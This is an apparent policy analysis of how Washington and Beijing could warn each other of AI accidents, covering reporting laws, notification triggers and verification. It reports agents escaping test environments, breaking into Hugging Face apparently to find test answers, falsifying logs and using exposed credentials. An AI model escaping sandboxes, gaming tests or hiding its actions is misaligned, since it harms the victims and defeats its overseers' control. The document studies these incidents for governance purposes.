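The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how long it can take to establish the facts. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when an agent escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers, apparently to look for the test answers. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*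 reported that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Officials may have heard before the public. But if the victim had been a Chinese company, investigators in Beijing might have spent more than a week studying an attack from the United States before any American could tell them that nobody had ordered it.

Agents can also make detection harder. VOA reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

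California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges a more recent lapse, though no court has tested the allegations. On 20 September, the day Bessent made his proposal in New York, an agent in training allegedly escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, so it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

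The complaint also says that OpenAI publicly reported 27 losses of control but told state investigators of more than 80. Many may have been minor, and OpenAI responded that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Still, a foreign government relying on the company's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents the company knew of.

### Telling the home government

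Chinese law sets much shorter deadlines than American law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued incident-reporting measures in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives the full text in English. Several Chinese laws already included a duty to report cyber incidents, as Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains. The measures classify the incidents and set out how to report them.

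In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on reporting AI incidents, and the safety agreement the White House organised with the major AI companies is not binding. State laws set the reporting deadlines. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), singles out New York's shorter reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

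| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | AI developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | AI developers to a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | AI developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China, critical infrastructure | Operators to the responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour |
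| China, central government bodies | Operators to their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| China, other networks | Operators to the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |

New York also has a 24-hour limit for reporting imminent danger, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. In China, the agency that receives a report on one of the most serious incidents must pass it to the national level within another 30 minutes to an hour.

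If a company discovers a grave incident at nine on a Monday morning, even the slowest Chinese route gets the report to the national regulator by two that afternoon. New York's general deadline is Thursday morning, and California's is Tuesday, 15 days after the discovery. The agent was active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so even a report that met New York's deadline could have arrived after the agent had finished.

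A report filed with California may also never reach the federal government. State officials may pass it on, but the law does not require them to, and they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. The White House could therefore promise to warn Beijing within hours but lack the necessary information because state officials had lawfully kept it.

Many accidents would never reach that office. SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

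- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

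The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could apply. Falsified logs look like deception, but a company's lawyers could dispute who was deceived and whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

China's measures have different gaps. They cover cybersecurity incidents, meaning harm to networks, information systems or data, and do not mention AI. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent damaged only computers abroad, it is not clear that the laboratory would have to report anything. Incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules.

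On paper, Beijing would probably learn of a serious accident on a Chinese network much sooner than Washington would learn of one in an American laboratory. Companies can report faster than the law requires. Chinese companies have more reason to report quickly, because the measures increase the penalty if a late or false report leads to significant harm, and can reduce or waive it for those who report properly.

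Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. American nuclear regulation offers a model for domestic reporting. A power plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity, and must keep reporting as the incident develops. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on these rules to propose named contacts at each AI company and at a government agency, with 24-hour telephone lines.

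Washington could adopt that system without overriding California. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, according to Counsel Stack. Until Congress acts, the White House could ask for the same contacts and a deadline of a few hours under its voluntary agreement with the companies. A voluntary request would be weaker than a law, but officials could call all the companies in a morning, since only a handful in America build the most capable models.

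### Deciding what counts

The duty officer who receives a company's report has to decide whether it is serious enough to send abroad. Health officials make the same kind of decision using Annex 2 of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005). The annex lists a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, that a government must always report. For other events, officials answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are "yes", the government must notify the organisation.

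Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to send the notification. Leaving aside whether governments have obeyed, the design has two features that suit AI. Officials do not need to know the cause, and the test favours reporting. They must notify if they answer "yes" to at least two of four yes-or-no questions, which covers 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers. Requiring three would cover only 5.

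A version for the US–China channel might read as follows. It is only an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

1. Has the event killed or seriously injured people or stopped an essential service, or is it likely to do so within a week?
2. Is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions, or are they unable to stop it?
3. Has the event reached computers in the other country, or could it do so before anyone contains it?
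4. Could the other government reasonably mistake the event for a deliberate attack?

Two "yes" answers would require a first message within six hours. The fourth question replaces the one about travel and trade, since both concern whether another government may overreact.

Three events would require a message within an hour, whatever the answers: an AI system interferes with nuclear command or early warning, attacks the other country's essential services without human orders, or copies itself to computers its developer does not control.

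*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar list for international use, which includes the theft of model weights. That item would not work between these two governments. If thieves stole an American model's weights, Washington would suspect Chinese spies and would be unlikely to report the loss to Beijing.

Gomez and colleagues built a sequence of eight criteria and applied it to ten real incidents. Five warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no action. The criteria worked reliably on severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI cause, but less well on harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI, for example, found that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A harm like this always affects many countries, so a trigger based on spread would either stay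 on permanently or never go off. Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal changes in the rate. Since the line has to work within hours, it is simpler to leave such harms to the AI dialogue.

The researchers also tested a military case, the AI systems that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose targets, but discarded it because existing regulations exclude military systems. A US–China agreement with the same exclusion would not cover some of the accidents most likely to start a conflict.

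Governments can instead write triggers as numbers. China's classification of cyber incidents includes cut-offs for incidents that disrupt transport or utilities for more than 10 million people or leak the personal data of 100 million, according to Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules*. Numbers leave officials less room for excuses. But nobody knows the totals in the first hours of an incident, and an AI agent inside a nuclear command system could be extremely dangerous before it had hurt anyone.

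### Three test cases

The table applies the illustrative questions to the events of 2026 and to some variations on them.

| Event | Serious harm? | Out of control? | Reaches the other country? | Looks like an attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American agent enters an Australian government portal | No | Yes | No | No | No duty |
| Same agent enters a Chinese government portal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notify |
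| Agents attack Hugging Face and are still active | No | Yes | Yes | No | Notify |
| Faulty AI software closes one hospital at home | Yes | No | No | No | No duty |
| Runaway agent closes a hospital in the other country | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notify within an hour |
| AI finds weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Depends on the first answer |

In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Under the illustrative questions, the United States would not have to warn China about this, although it ought to tell Australia. A break-in at a Chinese ministry would require a warning even if the model took nothing, because Chinese officials would see an intrusion from an American company's computers and might well suspect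 the US government.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. While the agents were loose on the internet, they could have reached Chinese computers, so the answer to the third question is "yes". But an official who waited until the agents had been contained could answer "no" and stay silent. The agreement should therefore require officials to judge an event by its most dangerous moment.

Triolo's simpler trigger would be any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. It is easy to apply and would cover the Hugging Face case immediately. It would also cover trivial break-ins, and if even a fraction of OpenAI's 80 losses of control involved one, a single company could set off frequent warnings.

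Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The example given to VOA was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under the illustrative questions, a government must warn the other if the attack crosses the border, but not if a hospital's own scheduling software breaks down, however bad the consequences, because the other government can neither help nor be harmed.

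That would change if hospitals in both countries ran the same model, since the fault could then appear in the other country too. This is quite plausible, because Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download. But while the hospital knows patients are in danger, only the developer may know that the model is at fault. Gomez and colleagues found this split in knowledge in most kinds of AI incident, and observed that developers, who see the danger first, have the least incentive to report it.

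On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The statement mentions no other government, and no public account reports any notice to China.

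Chinese officials may therefore have learned of the weaknesses when the public did. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from recent discoveries by AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long Washington knew before it told anyone else.

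This case is unclear under the illustrative questions. The weaknesses could affect computers everywhere, but no AI system disobeyed anyone, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The outcome depends on whether serious harm is likely within a week. An American official could honestly answer "no", and would have a strong reason to, because a government may be able to read its rivals' messages if it learns of such a weakness before they do. It would be better to leave discoveries of weaknesses out of the incident trigger and handle them separately, unless an AI system has already used one to attack somebody.

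### Clearing and sending the message

Once the duty officer has two "yes" answers, other officials have to agree to tell the rival. An American warning would probably be delayed longest at this step, because the security agencies that accused Chinese companies of copying American models and the officials who run export controls would want a say. A Chinese warning would presumably need the approval of the state security ministry.

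The two governments could shorten this step by approving the form of the first message in advance. The message would state what kind of system is involved, when the event started, whether it is still going on, whether anyone ordered it, and how the other side can protect itself. It would not name any company or model or explain how the system got around its safeguards.

A first message needs little information, as the governments' own forms show. California asks companies for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the company was using the model internally. New York also asks for these, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. China asks for much more, including probable causes, possible attackers and the vulnerabilities they used, details that no government would want to give a rival. But a Chinese company that cannot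 work out the causes in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, and the same rule would suit the channel.

Since 1959, US agencies have used CRITIC (Critical Information Communications) to send urgent national-security warnings quickly to top officials, including the president. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting it to report dangerous AI capabilities and letting government contractors start a message. The proposal concerns a single state-backed AI project, but private laboratories could use the same route.

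Sending the message should take minutes once the line exists. The sender should write in its own language and let the recipient translate, as Washington and Moscow did on their hotline, so that no tired official has to draft a warning in a foreign language. The receiving office should confirm that the message arrived and that a person has read it. If no confirmation comes within, say, 30 minutes, the sender should try the embassy and the military line.

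Regular practice is the best protection against an unanswered call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology in California, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a global crisis-communication system that keeps working under strain. A daily test message would be an easy start. It would show within a week whether anyone was on duty, without requiring either side to disclose anything about AI.

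The first reply could be brief, reporting only whether the recipient sees any damage and has taken protective steps. The sender should then send daily updates until the event ends and a closing report within 30 days, the time China's measures allow companies after they resolve an incident. SB 53 permits but does not require a company to amend its first report, so an American official might have nothing new to pass on.

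In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Reviews matter because officials will misjudge some early cases, and they can correct the trigger for notification only if they discuss the mistakes.

### Which line to use

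A president, a general and an engineer could each answer a call about an AI accident, and each would be useful in different circumstances.

| Line | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | An AI system has touched nuclear command, or one side is preparing to retaliate | Leaders lack technical detail, and a call alarms everyone |
| Military line | Drones, ships or aircraft under AI control behave dangerously | Officers have no authority over private laboratories and may assume an attack |
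| Technical office | An agent escapes, a shared model fails, or the facts are unclear | Engineers cannot stop a retaliation |

The line between leaders is the most famous kind because of the link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. Before then, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand urgent messages to a telegraph runner. Leaders later used the link during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as Christian Ruhl recounted in a 2024 Lawfare proposal for an AI incident hotline. In both cases, the leaders knew roughly what was happening and needed to explain their intentions. But in the early hours of an AI accident, even the government responsible may not know what its country's system is doing.

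Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. The nearest precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that a warning should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Godek and Elmgren would bring in technical officials and industry, and adapt existing defence channels for military AI.

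These proposals can be combined. The technical office should receive every first message, and the agreement should list the few events that the office's staff must report immediately to the leaders or the armed forces. At present, however, trade officials run the AI dialogue, and they are unlikely to know how to read an agent's logs or to have the authority to reassure military commanders.

### False alarms, deception and exploitable flaws

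Serious incidents are rare, so even careful officials will send many false alarms. Suppose officials in one country examine 410 incidents in a year, of which 10 are serious. They recognise 9 of the serious ones, but they also mistake 5% of the 400 harmless ones, or 20, for serious. The other government receives 29 warnings, and more than two-thirds are false alarms. After a year, its staff may stop paying attention to the warnings.

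A stricter trigger would reduce the number of false alarms but miss more real accidents. It is better to label each warning "possible", "probable" or "confirmed" and let the sender withdraw it without penalty. Companies and governments also need to know that nobody will use an honest warning against them. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the two governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of responsibility.

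An attacker could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the victim may be unable to tell them apart. A government could break into a rival's power grid and then report that an AI agent had escaped. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* lists honest reports of this kind, explaining that an autonomous system has done something that could look like an attack, among the channel's main uses.

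The best defence against a false warning is to give the message no legal or military effect. The recipient should remain free to shut the agent out, investigate and demand compensation. The sender should have to stop the activity and hand over enough of the agent's records to support its account. A liar could forge the records, but they would have to match the victim's own logs, and stopping the activity would mean losing the access gained in the attack.

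A false warning could also trick the recipient into switching off something important. Staff should check every message through a second route and take no drastic step on the sender's word alone. A government might send invented warnings to learn about its rival's defences from the replies, which is another reason to keep the first reply short.

**Exploitable flaws.** If a warning describes how an agent broke into one hospital's systems, the recipient could use the same method against another. Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported. The sender can describe the protective step and leave out the method. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with the cryptographic weaknesses, urging everyone to move to newer encryption standards that do not share them and keeping their methods secret.

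This works when a remedy is ready. If there is none, the sender has to choose between leaving the other country exposed and telling a rival about a flaw that the sender's own hospitals still have. The agreement could let the sender withhold the details for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, while its engineers prepare a repair. The sender should still have to report at once that an agent is loose and which kinds of computers it is attacking, because the recipient can disconnect those computers without knowing how the attack works.

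## How each side can check that the other is reporting

A government cannot tell from silence alone whether its rival has broken a duty to notify. Suppose Washington and Beijing had agreed to notify each other of AI accidents, and three months passed without a message from Beijing. There may have been no reportable accident in China, or a company may have had one and never told the government. Chinese officials may also have known of an accident and kept quiet, which is the only one of these cases that would be a deliberate breach.

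Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, trace this difficulty to an uneven burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence, and even then a hidden team could exist. They also distinguish two qualities a government would want in the information it receives. Information is authentic if it is true as far as the sender knows and comes from an agreed process. It is complete if the sender has withheld nothing it promised to share.

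American engineers could check whether a Chinese warning was authentic by comparing it with logs from the computers the agent attacked, but checking the warnings they received would not show whether others were missing.

### Three explanations for silence

Suppose, for illustration, that a reportable accident happens in 20 months out of 100, and that the government learns of 15 of these accidents and reports 10. Its rival then hears nothing in 90 months. In 80 of them there was no accident, in 5 the government did not know of the accident, and in 5 it hid what it knew. If the rival treated every silent month as a cover-up, it would be wrong in 85 of the 90.

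If the rival independently discovers that an accident happened in one of the silent months, it can rule out the explanation that there was nothing to report. With these numbers, ignorance and concealment are then equally likely. To tell which is true, the rival needs evidence of what officials knew and when, such as a victim's dated complaint to a ministry.

A country's domestic reporting system offers indirect evidence of whether its government knew about an accident it didn't report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades such systems partly on whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific AI incidents since 2024, and on whether they responded to incidents listed in public databases. If a government with a good record on both said it hadn't known about a serious accident, that would be hard to believe, but a government with a poor record might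 not have heard about it.

Evidence about what a government knew is also easy to dispute. Lim and Kok reported that US agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing rejected the whole accusation.

The two governments could make silence easier to interpret by making statements even when they have nothing to report. Each could send a short message every month that either lists its notifications or states that it knows of no reportable event. Each could also have the right to ask about a particular event and receive a written answer within, say, 72 hours. Neither government has proposed this. A determined government could still lie, but an official would have to sign a false statement, which the rival could present alongside any evidence it later found.

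### Estimating what a partner leaves out

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An observer can treat a partner's incident reports in the same way. Let n₁ be the number of incidents the partner reports, n₂ the number the observer finds independently, and m the number that appear on both lists. Then:

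- estimated reporting rate = m / n₂
- estimated total number of incidents = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the partner reports 12 incidents, the observer finds 8, and 6 are on both lists. The partner has reported 6 of the 8 incidents the observer found, or 75%. If it reported the rest at the same rate, its 12 reports are 75% of a total of 16. The two lists together contain 14 different incidents, so about 2 are on neither list.

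Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 6 of the 8 on the partner's list, the 95% confidence interval for the true reporting rate runs from about 35% to 97%. The method is better for detecting a partner that reports very little. If only 1 of the 8 had been on the list, the interval would run from under 1% to about 53%, and the observer could be fairly sure that the partner was leaving out a lot.

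A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, which they are not if the partner reports only what it thinks the observer has already seen.

| | Honest partner | Partner that reports what it thinks others have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that really happened | 16 | 40 |
| Reported by the partner (n₁) | 12 | 12 |
| Found by the observer (n₂) | 8 | 8 |
| On both lists (m) | 6 | 6 |
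| Estimated reporting rate | 75% | 75% |
| True reporting rate | 75% | 30% |
| Estimated total | 16 | 16 |

In the right-hand column the partner hides 28 incidents. It guesses which ones the observer knows about and is right about 6 of them. The observer sees the same figures as before and reaches the same reassuring conclusion.

This matters because a state benefits from hiding incidents when exposure is unlikely. In the earlier example, where a state gains 10 units from hiding and loses 40 if exposed, hiding is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one in four. An observer that finds 8 of 16 incidents is well above that threshold, but one that finds 8 of 40 is below it, so the partner still benefits from hiding.

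An honest partner can produce a milder version of the same error. Large, easily noticed accidents are likely to be on both lists and small ones on neither, so the estimated reporting rate will be too high and the estimated total number of accidents too low.

The observer can partly correct for this by keeping its own list secret until the partner's deadline has passed, then separating the incidents that appeared in the press from those it alone detected. Suppose the partner reported all 5 public incidents but only 1 of the 3 private ones. The overall rate is still 75%, but the rate is 100% for public incidents and 33% for private ones. Three incidents are too few to prove anything, but a gap like that over several years would be hard to explain innocently.

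Both sides must also use the same trigger for sending a warning, or the observer will count as omissions incidents that the partner never promised to report. The warnings must contain enough detail for the observer to match them to incidents. A first message that leaves out the company and the model can still give a starting time and the kind of computers under attack, which should usually be enough.

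The closest published proposal is about companies rather than states. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that policymakers support independent incident databases, since volunteers currently do most of the recording, and use them to check what the industry reports.

### Where independent evidence comes from

The estimate is only as good as the observer's own list. Six kinds of source could supply it or help to interpret it.

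| Source | What it can show about AI incidents | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means (a state's own observation from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence) | Unusual military movements, officials' conversations, the size of a data centre | Why a program misbehaved, unless someone talks about it |
| Security companies | Break-ins on customers' networks and the flaws that intruders used | Whether a government ordered the break-in |
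| Victims in third countries | The damage, with times and logs | Accidents that the developer contained |
| Whistleblowers | What a company or ministry knew, and when | Anything that no insider is willing to disclose |
| Published model evaluations | Whether a model could have caused an accident of a certain kind | Whether it did |
| Joint exercises | Whether the partner's office can send a warning quickly | Whether it would send an embarrassing one |

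Victims are probably the most useful source of evidence, because an accident that harms a foreign computer usually leaves traces there. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, people knew only that an "external AI agent" was thought to be responsible. So the victim could establish the damage and even the kind of attacker, but not who owned the agent.

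OpenAI's first report was incomplete. Its later review found that the agent had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agent relayed its traffic through one account and stored data in another. Someone tracing the attack back from Hugging Face might therefore have suspected an innocent customer first. OpenAI did not name the services and said it would continue to notify their owners directly, so a foreign government relying on its announcements still could not have identified every victim.

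Third countries have less reason than Washington or Beijing to protect either side's companies, and many of them now collect incident reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents. India's six-hour deadline for notifying its computer emergency team covers attacks that use AI. Under South Korean guidance, financial firms should report as soon as they are concerned that an incident may occur. The deadlines are not comparable, and outside the European Union no instrument sets a deadline for a defined level of severity. An analyst could use these records to confirm particular events but could not simply add them up.

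Security companies see many customers' networks at once, and some tried to measure how far China kept its 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft. They also learn about software flaws. OpenAI's agent had got out by exploiting a previously unknown weakness in a product made by the software company JFrog, which then published a repaired version. Rivals can learn from a repair that a weakness existed, but not that an AI system found it.

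AI developers monitor their own systems automatically, at a scale no one could match by hand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes such monitoring as necessary but not sufficient. Public databases fill some of the gaps, but one of the main ones, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds incidents by scanning reputable news media, so it misses any accident that a government keeps out of the news.

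**National technical means** worked well for counting missiles and ships, which are large and stay visible for years, but an AI failure may last only a few hours inside a computer. In spring 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had misidentified the material, and no one noticed until the aircraft were in the air. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* recounts that CNN broke the story months later. Chinese radar might have detected the aircraft, but nothing outside the American military would have revealed the chatbot's part in sending them.

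Intelligence agencies can still find things that developers miss. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez et al., 2026) tests its criteria on ten cases, including a group of incidents linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to the paper, intelligence analysts, journalists and independent media auditors uncovered the pattern without data from AI systems. Even complete access to every developer's records would not have exposed it.

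**Whistleblowers** can reveal what officials or managers knew, which the other sources cannot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because the result depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. An accident during a test might be known to only 30 people, which would reduce the chance to 26%. Whistleblowers are therefore a weaker protection against a hidden accident than against a hidden training project.

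Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the inspectors regularly. To check incident reports, an inspector could show staff the list of reported accidents and ask whether any were missing. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to let each other's officials do this, and an engineer who went directly to the rival government would risk prosecution as a spy. A domestic agency could question staff and pass on their answers, but the rival would then have to trust the agency.

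**Published evaluations** mainly help each side judge the other's excuses. If tests show that a model can find unknown flaws in software, its developer cannot credibly claim that the model was incapable of a break-in. American analysts can also run their own tests on the many Chinese models that are free to download. But the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased OpenAI model, which no outsider could have tested. Baker and colleagues note that checks on a company's public products do not reveal what it does with its private ones.

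Joint exercises test whether a government is able to report. The two sides could plant a fictional accident at a company, clearly marked as a drill, and time how long the warning took to reach the other capital. If it took three days, the rival would learn that silence after a real accident might be due to confusion rather than concealment. However, everyone taking part would know that nothing was at stake, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence of honesty.

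### Why governments rarely accept inspection

Inspectors could look for hidden accidents directly, but rival states have seldom let each other inspect anything important. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors who see enough to be sure a state is complying may also see enough to help its rival defeat it.

Their argument rests on a model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. In each period the attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitoring detects it with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount that the model applies to future gains, the arming state keeps the agreement if:

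[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the most that the other state can offer for compliance, which the arming state loses if it is caught. G is what the arming state would gain from the new weapon, compared with the outcome after punishment, and k is the cost of trying to get it. A successful attempt also counts as caught, because the weapon then becomes visible.

If λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 9, and monitoring must detect at least 39% of failed attempts for the agreement to hold. If the weapon is worth 150, the required detection rate rises to 67%. This required rate is the lower limit on transparency. The upper limit is the point at which inspectors learn so much that their government would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If that point is 50%, an agreement is possible only for the less valuable weapon.

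Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three settings. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, France demanded inspections to keep Germany weak, but Britain feared that inspectors would discover British weaknesses. The powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could observe for itself.

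A related problem is that some governments that discover cheating hesitate to publish the evidence, since publication may make cheating harder to detect next time. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on this. A government that learned of a hidden AI accident by intercepting a telephone call would immediately have to decide whether to publish the evidence.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 military technologies to explain why the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worse for some than for others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread.

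| Military and civilian uses | Spread | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range ballistic missiles | Agreements with a wide choice of methods for checking |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, combat aircraft | Agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear material | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
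| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Cyber weapons, satellites | Almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons are a discouraging precedent. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much about American satellites.

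States have sometimes accepted intrusive inspection when they feared the danger enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that many governments let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear sites because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Its case that governments would feel the same about AI rests partly on a statement signed by leading figures from the United States and China. Those signatories do not control either country's inspection policy, and neither government has yet acted as if it were as alarmed as they are.

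### Whether a warning agreement escapes the problem

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments stop trying to limit who has technologies in the dead zone and instead manage what states do with them by observing the effects. A state can then respond only after the damage. An incident agreement already works this way, and the delay is a smaller drawback than it would be for a ban, because nobody expects a warning before the accident has begun.

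The agreement therefore largely avoids the trade-off for accidents that cross a border. If a Chinese agent shuts down an American hospital's computers, the hospital's logs provide evidence without any American having to enter a Chinese laboratory. Investigators would still have to establish whose agent it was, which was slow in the Hugging Face case even though both companies were American and the developer confessed.

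Near misses are harder to check because they leave no victim to complain, as when an agent escapes a test environment and its developer stops it before it damages anything. To confirm that American companies had reported every such event, Chinese inspectors would need to read the companies' monitoring logs. Those logs may describe unreleased models and the safeguards around them, so checking would again risk exposing secrets. The two governments could reasonably require reports only of accidents that have reached other people's computers or are about to, and share information about near misses voluntarily. They would lose some valuable lessons, but each could check most of the other's required reporting from outside.

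Coe and Vaynman observe that even a voluntary report may let a rival infer things the sender did not intend to disclose. But a sender has more control over what its warning reveals than a host has over what an inspector notices. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times after the ship incident that cooperation on AI safety need not involve sharing core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

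### Checking computers and checking reports

Since 2024, researchers have done a lot of work on verifying AI agreements. Most of it concerns rules about computing, such as a limit on the size of the models a country may train, and does not address how to check whether a government reports its accidents.

Harack and colleagues estimate what states could verify now and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

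| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically possible only if the sending state considers the risk of misuse tolerable. Incident warnings fall between the top two rows of the table. The "yes" for sharing knowledge fits best with something like an agreed category of research, where both sides know roughly what should exist, but neither side can know in advance what accidents there will be to report. A system that detected emergencies independently would solve that problem, but Harack and colleagues do not think it is possible today and are unsure whether it will be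 even in five years.

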